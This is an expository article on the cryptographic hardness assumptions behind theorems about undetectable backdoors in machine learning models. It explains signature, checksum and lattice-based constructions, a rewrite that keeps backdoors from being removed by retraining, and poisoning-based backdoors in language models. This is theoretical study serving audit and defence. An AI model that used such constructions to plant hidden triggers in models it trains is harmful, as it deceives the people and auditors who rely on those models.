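# The Hardness Assumptions Behind Undetectable Backdoors and Related Impossibility Results in Machine Learning

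## What the theorems claim and what a hardness assumption is

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret change the model's output at will. Since 2022, cryptographers and learning theorists have proved a series of theorems about backdoors. Some show that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, and others show that a certain kind of defence cannot exist. Most of the theorems assume that some computational problem, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid of points, is as hard as it seems. A hardness assumption is an unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. How far to trust one of these theorems depends largely on its hardness assumption.

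### The bank and the secret switch

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) began this line of work and illustrates the danger with the example of a bank. The bank pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier that decides whether to approve a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the model on held-out examples and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a secret that lets it guarantee approval of any application by altering a few bits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and it can sell this to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's spot checks will almost certainly miss the backdoor, because altered applications hardly ever turn up among ordinary ones.

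The formal definition starts from an honest training algorithm, Train, which receives labelled examples and returns a classifier h with outputs +1 (approve) and −1 (reject). A backdoor is a pair of efficient algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor also trains on the examples, and returns a classifier g together with a backdoor key. Activate takes an application x and the key, and returns a new application x′ that lies within a fixed small distance of x and for which g(x′) = −g(x). This definition does not yet require the backdoor to be hidden, so even a model with a clumsy rule, such as reversing its decision whenever the amount ends in seven cents, has a backdoor in this sense.

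Training involves random choices, so honest training produces a distribution of models, and undetectability is defined by comparing backdoored models with that distribution. A tester receives one model, made by either Train or Backdoor, and has to guess which. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can do noticeably better than chance. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for testers who can only submit applications and see the decisions, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for testers who read the architecture and every weight. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* matches the black-box definition to a company with no machine learning staff, which only tries out the finished product. It matches the white-box definition to a company that knows exactly which network it wants and lacks only the hardware, and that will inspect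 the network it gets.

The white-box definition applies only when the distribution of honest models is known. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, the 2022 construction applies to networks with a single layer of random weights whose honest distribution everyone knows. A pre-trained model has fixed weights, and nobody can write down the distribution they came from, so it is unclear what a backdoored version should be indistinguishable from.

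A backdoor is non-replicable if buying and studying many cleaned profiles gives a fraudster no real help in cleaning a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues again define this by comparison. A fraudster who can request many cleaned profiles must have almost the same chance as one who has only the model of producing a fresh pair of nearby applications with opposite decisions. The definition cannot require that chance to be zero, because ordinary classifiers already have adversarial examples, inputs that a small change pushes across the decision boundary.

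Non-replicability and undetectability are independent. One backdoor in the 2022 paper, made with digital signatures, is non-replicable but only black-box undetectable. Another, for networks of random Fourier features, is white-box undetectable but replicable, because Snoogle activates it by adding the key to the input. Anyone who sees an application before and after cleaning can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on other applications.

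### Efficient testers and negligible advantages

A security parameter n, such as a key length or a lattice dimension, sets the size of the problem. An algorithm, which may be randomized, is efficient if its running time stays below some fixed power of n. A distinguisher is an algorithm that tries to tell samples of one distribution from samples of another. Here, its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "backdoored" on backdoored models and on honest ones. An auditor who flags 30% of both has an advantage of zero, while one who flags 90% of the backdoored models and 10% of the honest ones has an advantage of 0.8.

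According to the theorems, every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage, meaning one smaller than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but n⁻¹⁰ is not. The cutoff is polynomial because a tester who can ask for fresh samples can increase a small advantage by repeating the test. With an advantage of n⁻¹⁰, the tester needs roughly n²⁰ samples to become nearly certain, which is impractical but still polynomial. A negligible advantage remains negligible after any polynomial number of repetitions.

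### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

Much of cryptography is built on one-way functions. A function f is one-way if an efficient algorithm can compute it, but every efficient algorithm given f(x), for a random x, has only a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to the same value. The usual candidate is multiplication of two large primes, which is fast to compute but seems slow to reverse, at least without a quantum computer. Digital signatures exist if one-way functions do, so the signature backdoor requires only a weak assumption. According to *Quanta Magazine*, this backdoor is possible as long as any kind of cryptography is possible.

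A pseudorandom generator is a function G that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient tester can tell from a truly random one. If G turns n bits into 2n, it has only 2ⁿ seeds and so can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings. A tester with unlimited time could try every seed and would be right nearly always. An efficient tester doesn't have time to do this and, if G is pseudorandom, does at most negligibly better than guessing. Such generators exist exactly when one-way functions do.

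The two distributions in this example are statistically far apart but computationally close. Total variation distance measures statistical closeness as the largest advantage any distinguisher can have, however much computation it uses. Between the generator's output and random strings, this distance is almost 1. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues also go undetected because the tester has limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a construction in which the honest and backdoored models are close in total variation distance, so more computation would hardly help the tester.

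A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, and hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. Snoogle needs average-case hardness because it generates its instances at random, and many problems have a few hard instances but are usually easy on random ones. For the Fourier-feature backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues can start from the worst-case hardness of lattice problems, because earlier work shows that it carries over to random instances. For a second white-box backdoor, in a different type of network, they directly assume the average-case hardness of planted clique, the problem of telling a random graph from one in which somebody has hidden a set of mutually joined vertices.

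### Turning a detector into a solver

Every proof in this area centres on a reduction, which is a proof that anyone with an efficient solver for one problem could turn it into an efficient solver for another. For example, a short reduction shows that a pseudorandom generator G of the kind above is also a one-way function. Suppose that an efficient program, given an output of G, has probability ε of finding a seed that produces that output. A tester can run this program on any string y, feed the resulting seed into G, and answer "pseudorandom" if the result is y. The tester gives this answer with probability ε on outputs of G and with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ on random strings, because at most that fraction of strings have a seed. Its advantage is therefore at least ε − 2⁻ⁿ. Because G is a pseudorandom generator, this advantage is negligible, so ε is negligible too.

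The argument for the bank has the same structure. In the Fourier-feature network, an honest trainer draws the first-layer weights from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, and fits only the last layer to the data. Snoogle draws the first-layer weights from a distribution that looks Gaussian except for a striped pattern along one secret direction, and does everything else honestly. The hard problem is to distinguish vectors drawn from these two distributions.

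Now suppose the bank finds an auditor whose program detects Snoogle's models with advantage δ. Somebody who wants to solve the hard problem, and who holds a batch of vectors of unknown origin, can proceed as follows:

1. Install the vectors as the first layer of a network.
2. Train the last layer in the ordinary way.
3. Give the finished network to the auditor and repeat the auditor's verdict.

The auditor has examined an honest model if the vectors were Gaussian, and one of Snoogle's if they were striped. The match is exact in both cases, so the solver's advantage is also δ, and its running time is the training time plus the audit time. If no efficient solver exists, neither does the auditor. The argument requires that these steps can be carried out without the backdoor key, and they can, because Snoogle's training doesn't use the key after drawing the first layer.

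A similar argument can also work in the defender's favour. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples, which is how most published backdoors in language models work. If training on those examples installs the rule for what counts as a trigger, then training is an efficient way to learn that rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can do the same. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the success rates of the attack and of the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together for an easy rule, and both stayed at chance for a cryptographically hard one. The result does not apply to Snoogle, which tampers with the random numbers or writes the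 weights directly. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which the bank does not.

### Why nobody has proved the assumptions

A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P differs from NP, which is a famous open question in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve, and NP is the class in which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes". If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could invert any efficiently computable function f. Given an output y, the question "is there an input starting with 0 that f maps to y?" is in NP, because a suitable input is easy to check. An efficient algorithm could therefore answer it, then answer the same question about the second bit, and so on until it had found the whole input, so no function would be one-way.

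P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, but lower bounds, which are proofs that a problem needs at least a certain amount of computation, now look less hopeless than they did. In November, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which governs how fast the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected a lower bound of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

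Even a proof of P ≠ NP would probably not be enough to prove the assumptions behind the backdoor theorems. It would show that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case, but nobody knows how to prove from this that one-way functions exist, let alone that a particular lattice or graph problem is hard.

### How an assumption earns trust

Without a proof, the oldest kind of evidence for a hardness assumption is that capable people have tried to break it and failed. It is hard to say how much each failure should count. In 2024 a paper announced a quantum attack on lattice problems, and eight days later Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a mistake that invalidated it. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) records two reactions. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, thought the attack was psychologically significant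 because it showed how much remained to be discovered about quantum attacks on lattices. Craig Gentry, who built the first fully homomorphic encryption from lattices, was less impressed, because the attack did not work. Both seem partly right. An attack that fails because of an error, rather than because of a known barrier, gives only mild support to the assumption.

An assumption's age alone is also a poor guide to whether it is true. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the history of the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each, needs time 2 to the power of cn for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Researchers derived many other hardness results from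 it over 27 years, until OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. The algorithm's running time still grows far faster than any polynomial, so the result does not rule out one-way functions.

Much of the record of failed attacks predates AI systems, which have changed how much evidence that record provides. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate in the US standards process. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computation, working under a human researcher who did not specialize in lattices. The attack still takes exponential time and does not extend to lattice cryptography in general, but *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's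 designers withdrew the scheme.

The public record may also be incomplete. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that in early December the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to newer encryption because researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had found separate weaknesses. As of 5 December, nobody had publicly broken any encryption in use.

Worst-case reductions are another kind of evidence for a hardness assumption. With such a reduction, an efficient algorithm for random instances would also give one for every instance of some older problem. The random instances are therefore hard if the older problem is hard in the worst case, so past failures to solve the older problem efficiently also support the assumption. No comparable reduction is known for planted clique.

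Researchers can also prove lower bounds against restricted classes of algorithm. A statistical-query algorithm, for example, has access only to approximate averages over the distribution, not to individual samples. Goldwasser and colleagues cite proofs that such algorithms need superpolynomial work on problems closely related to the striped Gaussians, even though a polynomial number of samples contains enough information to solve them. They take this as evidence that many families of techniques may fail. The evidence is real but limited, because some problems that are hard for statistical-query algorithms are easy for other methods. No efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn a parity function (whether the sum of some secret subset of bits is odd), but Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, learns it easily when the data contain no noise.

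Using a hardness assumption in a standard attracts attackers and gives them a reason to publish. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, rest on lattice problems. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare. But a standard and a theorem may rely on different versions of a problem. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure for speed, whereas the Fourier-feature backdoor relies on lattices in general.

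That difference became important in November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal version of its model Claude, for certain module-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, attributes the speedup to the algebraic structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and other results in the same release strengthened the theory behind them. The release therefore weakened the case for the module-lattice assumption while strengthening the case for the unstructured one. CIRG also asked AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent, which is the information needed to judge a record of failed attacks.

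### Broken assumptions and finite models

The theorems have the form "if this problem is hard, no efficient detector exists". If the problem turns out to be easy, the proof no longer applies, but the conclusion may still be true, because the reduction turns detectors into solvers and may not turn solvers into detectors. An algorithm for finding short lattice vectors would void the guarantee behind Snoogle's Fourier-feature backdoor, but the bank would still have to work out how to use it on the network's weights. An algorithm for the last problem in the chain, telling striped vectors from Gaussian ones, could be applied directly to the network's first layer, provided that the layer contains enough vectors.

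The theorems are also hard to apply to an actual model because they describe what happens as the security parameter grows without limit, while Snoogle delivers one network of one size. A function such as 2 to the power of −n/100 is negligible, yet at n = 100 it equals one half. Reductions also add running time. If, for illustration, a reduction multiplies a detector's running time by n⁵ and n is 500, the factor is about 2⁴⁵. The hardness of a problem that takes 2¹⁰⁰ operations to solve would then rule out only detectors that need fewer than about 2⁵⁵ operations.

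An algorithm with a better growth rate can also be useless at practical sizes. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the refutation's own parameters that the new 3-SAT algorithm is an exhaustive search until the input has 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The lattice attack is similar. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, its running time is n to the power of a constant times log n. This eventually exceeds every polynomial, so an assumption that rules out only polynomial-time algorithms formally survives. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) nevertheless concludes that the structured problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, since cryptographers had counted on much faster growth. But CIRG puts the work needed to attack even the smallest standard parameters at well above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum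 operations, far more than the attacks already known require. The speedup appears as n grows, while the standards keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components.

Hardly anyone has calculated how many operations a tester would need to detect a backdoor in a particular network. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns the Fourier-feature construction into code but lists the hardness reduction among the parts it leaves out. For the resulting networks, the number of operations depends on the dimension, the noise and the number of features, and the theorem does not specify it.

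## Digital signatures and backdoors seen only through queries

The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues works on any classifier. Snoogle trains an honest model h and adds a component that checks each application for a valid digital signature. The component overrides h if it finds one, and otherwise the delivered model returns h's answer.

### Signature schemes and forgery

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms:

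- Gen takes the security parameter n and produces a random pair of keys, a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk.
- Sign takes sk and a message m and produces a signature σ.
- Verify takes vk, m and σ, and accepts or rejects. It accepts whatever Sign produces with the matching key.

Cryptographers define security by a game. A forger receives vk and may request signatures on any messages, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures. It wins if it outputs a message-signature pair that Verify accepts and that differs from every pair it obtained through its requests. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger has only a negligible chance of winning. "Strongly" means that a new signature on an already signed message also counts as a win, whereas ordinary unforgeability counts only new messages.

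### How the signature takes over the model

Treat an application as a string of d bits and split it into three parts (w, y, σ). The last part, σ, is as long as a signature, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. Snoogle runs Gen, keeps sk as the backdoor key, and delivers the model g defined by

g(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To get an application approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs (w, 0) and writes the signature over the final part. If signatures have n bits, this changes at most n + 1 bits and moves the application a Euclidean distance of at most √(n + 1).

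The overwritten bits have to be ones whose changes nobody will notice. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, needs 512 bits, far more than the last digits of a loan amount can hold, so the bank would have to accept longer inputs, such as scanned documents. Images have enough room, and *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) builds the backdoor into image classifiers by hiding the message and signature in the lowest bits of chosen pixels. The paper assumes strong unforgeability. It also assumes that the user can only query the model, because the verifier is a separate circuit beside the network.

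### Why queries do not reveal it

Suppose a tester who can only submit applications tells g from h with advantage δ. The two models answer identically until the tester submits an application that contains a valid signature, so the tester must do this with probability at least δ. A forger can exploit that:

1. Receive vk in the forgery game, train h, and build g from the two.
2. Run the tester and answer its queries with g.
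3. Run Verify on every query and output the first one that passes.

The forger wins with probability at least δ, so δ is negligible if the scheme is unforgeable.

The forger could also have shown the tester all of g's weights, because g contains vk but not sk. The same reduction therefore proves a stronger result than black-box undetectability. Even someone who reads the whole model and sees that it has a backdoor cannot efficiently find any application on which g and h differ.

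### Why bought examples do not help

In the proof of non-replicability, a fraudster has bought many cleaned applications and wants a fresh pair of nearby ones with opposite decisions. The proof first shows that, except with negligible probability, neither application in his pair contains a valid signature. If one did, it would differ from every application he had bought, so it would contain either a valid signature on a message Snoogle never signed or a new signature on a message Snoogle did sign. Both are forgeries, and the proof needs strong unforgeability to exclude the second kind.

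Suppose a second fraudster has the model but has bought no cleaned applications. He generates his own signing and verification keys, replaces Snoogle's verification key with his own, and runs the first fraudster's program on the altered model. Whenever the program requests a cleaned application, he signs one himself. The resulting pair of applications contains no valid signature under either verification key, so both decisions come from h. The pair therefore works just as well against Snoogle's original model, and the second fraudster has matched the first without buying anything.

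This argument requires both members of the pair to be fresh, but the 2022 paper's definition for classifiers requires this of only one. Read literally, that definition would let a fraudster win by handing back a cleaned application he had bought together with its uncleaned original. Requiring both to be fresh removes the loophole without changing the construction.

### The checksum version, which needs no cryptography

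Before the signature construction, Goldwasser and colleagues present a simpler one that uses a checksum. Snoogle divides the d input coordinates into n groups and draws a secret string v of n random bits. For each group, the model computes a parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the group's coordinates are non-negative and 0 otherwise. If all n parities match v, the model outputs the sign of one particular coordinate. Otherwise it returns h's output. Snoogle can activate the backdoor on any input by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate in each group, plus the coordinate that sets the output, without changing any magnitudes.

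Each parity of a fixed input matches the corresponding random bit with probability 1/2, so the input triggers the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For q fixed inputs, the union bound says that the probability that at least one of them triggers it is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

Pr[some input triggers] ≤ 2⁻ⁿ + … + 2⁻ⁿ = q · 2⁻ⁿ.

Choosing each query after seeing earlier answers does not help a tester find the backdoor. Until a query triggers the backdoor, every answer comes from h and carries no information about v. Until then, the tester therefore sends the same queries it would have sent to h, and the chance that one of them triggers the backdoor is the same as if Snoogle had drawn v after seeing the whole list. With n = 128, a tester that makes 2⁴⁰ queries, about a trillion, finds the backdoor with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁸.

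This calculation doesn't limit the tester's computing power, so black-box undetectability needs only a limit on the number of queries, not a hardness assumption. It would hold even if one-way functions did not exist. One consequence for robustness testing would hold too. If h came from an ideal training method that leaves no adversarial examples, adding the checksum would give every input an adversarial example, and no feasible number of queries would reveal the change.

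The checksum does not protect against anyone who learns more than the model's answers. Anyone who can read the weights sees v and can activate the backdoor at will. Anyone who knows the grouping and obtains one cleaned application can do the same, because the application's parities equal v.

A one-way function f would be enough to stop someone who reads the weights from activating the backdoor. Snoogle could pick a random password s, store only f(s) in the model, and have the model trigger whenever part of the input is a string that f maps to f(s). Finding such a string means inverting f. But the first customer to receive a cleaned application could copy the password into any other application. A signature prevents this because it is valid only for the application that Snoogle signed. With signatures, the hardness assumption guarantees both that reading the weights does not reveal how to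 activate the backdoor and that seeing it activated does not help with activating it on new inputs.

### What a reader of the weights can do

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the verifier, but they show that it need not make the network much deeper. Any Boolean circuit whose gates have a bounded number of inputs can be turned into a neural network of the same depth, so the verifier can be added alongside the original layers, though an inspector may well recognize it. If the signature also includes a transcript of the verification, the model only has to check many small steps in parallel and combine the results, which takes a constant number of layers. The transcript makes the signature longer, which requires a larger change to the input.

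With certain lattice-based signatures, the verifier becomes a four-layer network that looks more like an ordinary trained one, though the authors could not prove it undetectable. Hiding the verifier by obfuscation requires further assumptions.

An inspector who recognizes the verifier can remove it. Retraining the model is less reliable, because further training depends on how the model behaves on the bank's data. None of that data contains a valid signature, so most natural versions of the backdoor survive. Snoogle can also guarantee that the backdoor survives by rewriting the network so that changing any single weight leaves the output the same. The gradient of every loss function is then zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. The paper shows how to rewrite any network this way by adding one layer and increasing its size by a constant factor.

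The bank might do better to average the model's output over randomly altered copies of an application, which would usually spoil a signature without anyone having to find the verifier. Snoogle can protect the signature with an error-correcting code, but only against noise that is small compared with the changes the backdoor makes to the application.

### From one-way functions to signatures

Moni Naor and Moti Yung in 1989, and John Rompel in 1990, proved that signatures can be built from any one-way function f. The construction starts from a scheme by Leslie Lamport that can sign one message. For each bit of the message, the signer picks two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes f of both. To sign, the signer reveals the string that matches each bit. To sign a different message, a forger must supply at least one string that the signer has not revealed, which requires inverting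 f.

A second signature with the same key would reveal too many strings. The signer can avoid this by signing, along with each message, a new verification key for the next message. But a Lamport key is much longer than the messages it can sign, so it cannot sign another key directly.

Naor and Yung avoided this by first shrinking the message with a universal one-way hash function. This is a family of compressing functions for which an attacker who must commit to one input before learning which function the signer will use cannot efficiently find a second input with the same output. They built such families from one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that are one-to-one and preserve the length of their input. Rompel built them from any one-way function.

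Secure signatures also imply one-way functions. Gen turns random bits into a verification key, and anyone who could reverse that step could find random bits that produce the same key, then run Gen on them to get a working signing key. Secure signatures therefore exist exactly when one-way functions do. Learning with errors and pseudorandom functions, which support other theorems in this area, each imply one-way functions, but no one knows how to derive learning with errors from one-way functions alone. The signature theorem's assumption is therefore about as weak as a cryptographic assumption can be.

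Rompel's construction is far too slow to use. The closest practical scheme is probably SLH-DSA, a US standard that builds signatures from hash functions. Its shortest signatures are 7,856 bytes, or 62,848 bits. That is too long for a loan form, but it would fit in the lowest bits of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 image.

### Broken schemes and the general assumption

Individual signature schemes fail fairly often. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke the smallest proposed version of Rainbow, a finalist in the US competition for post-quantum signatures, in about a weekend on a laptop. Rainbow relied on the difficulty of solving certain systems of quadratic equations. The July 2026 attack on HAWK exploited a symmetry in the scheme's lattice. According to Anthropic, it reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the small HAWK-256 version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and doubling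 the key size would restore the original security. Both attacks depended on structure that a one-way function need not have.

In RSA signatures, which are much older, the signer publishes a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who factors N can compute the signing key. The public factoring record was 829 bits from 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit challenge number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit one with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

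The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes these records to engineering speedups from adapting the standard factoring algorithm to run on graphics processors. It estimates that the 896-bit number took about 30 processor-years, and extrapolates that a 1024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work and a 2048-bit key about 35 billion times as much. These figures are rough because they ignore memory limits and lower-order terms, but they agree with the conclusion in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) that 2048-bit keys remain out of reach for ordinary computers.

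Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) relays a report of research from September on a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring N, which cuts the computing resources required by orders of magnitude. The unforgeability of RSA signatures is thus a stronger assumption than the hardness of factoring, since it can fail while factoring remains hard.

In December the evidence against the older schemes grew, though the details are secret. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the weaknesses behind the National Security Agency's warning are in the mathematics underlying some current cryptography and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.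 If Prince is right, the most widely used signature schemes are weaker than people thought.

None of this affects the theorem, which says that a backdoor exists if any one-way function does. Snoogle can choose the scheme, and to refute the assumption someone would have to show how to invert every candidate function, including those behind hash-based signatures. A run of failures in unrelated families would be reason to trust the remaining candidates less, but RSA, Rainbow and HAWK failed, or came under suspicion, for reasons specific to each.

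A broken scheme does matter for a model that already contains it, because Snoogle cannot change the verifier after delivery. If the model uses RSA and somebody learns to forge RSA signatures, anyone who reads N from the weights can clean applications without paying Snoogle, so the backdoor is no longer non-replicable. A bank that only submits applications gains nothing from this, because it does not know N. A fixed string is hardly ever a valid signature under a randomly chosen key, so the union bound used for the checksum applies here too.

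### Signatures used to defend a classifier

Three years before the backdoor theorem, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, used signatures for the opposite purpose, to protect a classifier. They start with any classifier h that has a small error rate α on ordinary inputs but is vulnerable to small changes in them. They then change the learning problem so that every input x comes with a signature on x and the key to verify it. The new classifier outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and otherwise reports tampering. An attacker succeeds only if the new classifier outputs a wrong label instead of reporting tampering.

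An attacker who changes x needs a signature on the new version. He could try to replace the verification key with his own, so Garg and colleagues encode the key with an error-correcting code. Replacing it would then mean changing a constant fraction of the encoded bits. An efficient attacker who changes fewer bits than that succeeds with probability at most α plus a negligible amount. An attacker with unlimited time can find a valid signature by exhaustive search, and then needs to change only the signature and the few bits that fool h.

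For this gap to be large, signatures must be very short, growing in length only as a power of log n. Exhaustive search over such short strings takes little more than polynomial time, so ordinary one-way functions are not enough. Garg and colleagues assume exponentially hard ones, a stronger assumption than the backdoor theorem makes.

Photographs and loan applications do not come with signatures from an honest source, so the learning problem could look ad hoc. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this and present their construction as a proof that such problems exist. In effect, the signature authenticates the input before h sees it. This would be useful wherever a trusted camera or sensor could sign its data, but it does not make h itself more robust. Garg and colleagues also give a version that must always output a label. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against it, while computationally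 unlimited ones succeed about half the time, but it works only for a specially designed problem.

They also prove a converse. If the inputs can be sampled efficiently, and efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones against some classifier, then it is possible to generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but one that no efficient algorithm can find. This is average-case hardness in NP, which is weaker than a one-way function because a one-way function would require generating each formula together with its solution. A defence of this kind therefore requires some computational hardness, unlike a backdoor that only has to withstand queries.

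## Learning with errors and its continuous version

Snoogle's backdoor for networks of random Fourier features depends on vectors that look Gaussian except for stripes along a secret direction. Detecting the stripes is a form of continuous learning with errors (CLWE). The argument that CLWE is hard relies on the hardness of learning with errors (LWE), the problem behind much post-quantum encryption, which in turn relies on the hardness of older lattice problems.

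### Lattices and short vectors

A two-dimensional lattice is an infinite set of dots at the corners of identical parallelograms that tile the plane. Two arrows between dots form a basis if whole-number combinations of them lead from any dot to every other. The same lattice has many bases, and some make its shape hard to see. For example, the arrows (8, 5) and (5, 3) generate the square grid, although both are more than five units long and they point in nearly the same direction. Five copies of the second minus three copies of the first give (1, 0), one of the grid's shortest arrows.

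In two dimensions a simple procedure always finds a shortest arrow. In n dimensions, a lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of n independent vectors, and every known method of finding the shortest one in an arbitrary lattice takes time exponential in n. The theorems use two approximate versions of this task, each with an approximation factor f:

- GapSVP gives a basis and a length d, and asks whether the shortest non-zero vector has length at most d or more than f·d. One of the two is guaranteed to hold.
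- SIVP asks for n linearly independent lattice vectors, the longest of which is at most f times as long as it has to be.

Both problems become easier as f grows. The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, solves them in polynomial time when f is exponential in n. Cryptography relies on the problems being hard when f is polynomial in n.

### Noisy equations

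Suppose that s₁ and s₂ are secret numbers modulo 17, so that only remainders after division by 17 count. From the equations

5s₁ + 3s₂ = 7 and 6s₁ + 2s₂ = 4 (mod 17)

Gaussian elimination finds s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 7. Suppose the first right-hand side has an error of +1 and the second an error of −1, making them 8 and 3. Elimination then gives s₁ = 14 and s₂ = 2. To cancel one unknown, elimination multiplies the equations by large numbers, which also multiplies the errors. Here the errors grew from ±1 to 10 and 12, and modulo 17 errors of that size destroy all the information.

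Extra equations make it easy to check an answer. A third equation, s₁ + 4s₂ ≈ 15, rules out (14, 2), which makes the left-hand side 5. Testing all 289 possible secrets this way is easy with two unknowns, but with n unknowns modulo q there are qⁿ possible secrets.

Oded Regev introduced the general problem in 2005. An LWE sample is a pair (a, b), where a is a uniformly random vector of n numbers modulo q and

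b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e (mod q).

The secret vector s is the same in every sample, ⟨a, s⟩ is the inner product a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, and e is a fresh Gaussian error whose standard deviation σ is much smaller than q. The search problem is to find s. The decision problem, which is the one that matters for undetectability, is to distinguish these samples from pairs in which b is random.

Regev showed that search and decision LWE are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, when q is a prime of polynomial size. Given a distinguisher, a solver guesses a value g for s₁, picks a random number r for each sample, and adds r to a₁ and r·g to b. If the guess is right, the result is another valid LWE sample, and if it is wrong, b becomes uniformly random. The solver can therefore use the distinguisher to find which of the q guesses is correct, then repeat the process for every other coordinate.

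The most direct way to build a distinguisher involves a lattice problem. If the example had another equation with coefficients (11, 5), its left-hand side would equal the sum of the first two. Adding the first two right-hand sides and subtracting the new one would cancel the secret and leave a combination of three small errors. If the right-hand sides were random, the result could be anything from 0 to 16. Such cancellations also exist in high dimensions, but the equations must be multiplied by small numbers to keep the combined error small. Finding these small multipliers means finding a short vector in a lattice.

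### Gaussian pancakes

The continuous version comes from *Continuous LWE* (2020), by Joan Bruna, Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang. A sample is a pair (y, z), where y is a vector of n independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1).

The secret s is now a unit vector, e is a Gaussian error with standard deviation β, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The decision problem is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which z is uniform between 0 and 1.

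The homogeneous form of the problem drops z and keeps only the vectors for which z is almost exactly 0. For these, γ⟨y, s⟩ is close to a whole number, so ⟨y, s⟩ is close to a multiple of 1/γ. The vectors therefore lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to s, which is why they are called Gaussian pancakes. In every direction perpendicular to s, their distribution is Gaussian. With γ = 20 and β = 0.01, for example, the layers are 0.05 apart and about 0.0005 thick, and most of the data falls in the 80 or so layers nearest the centre.

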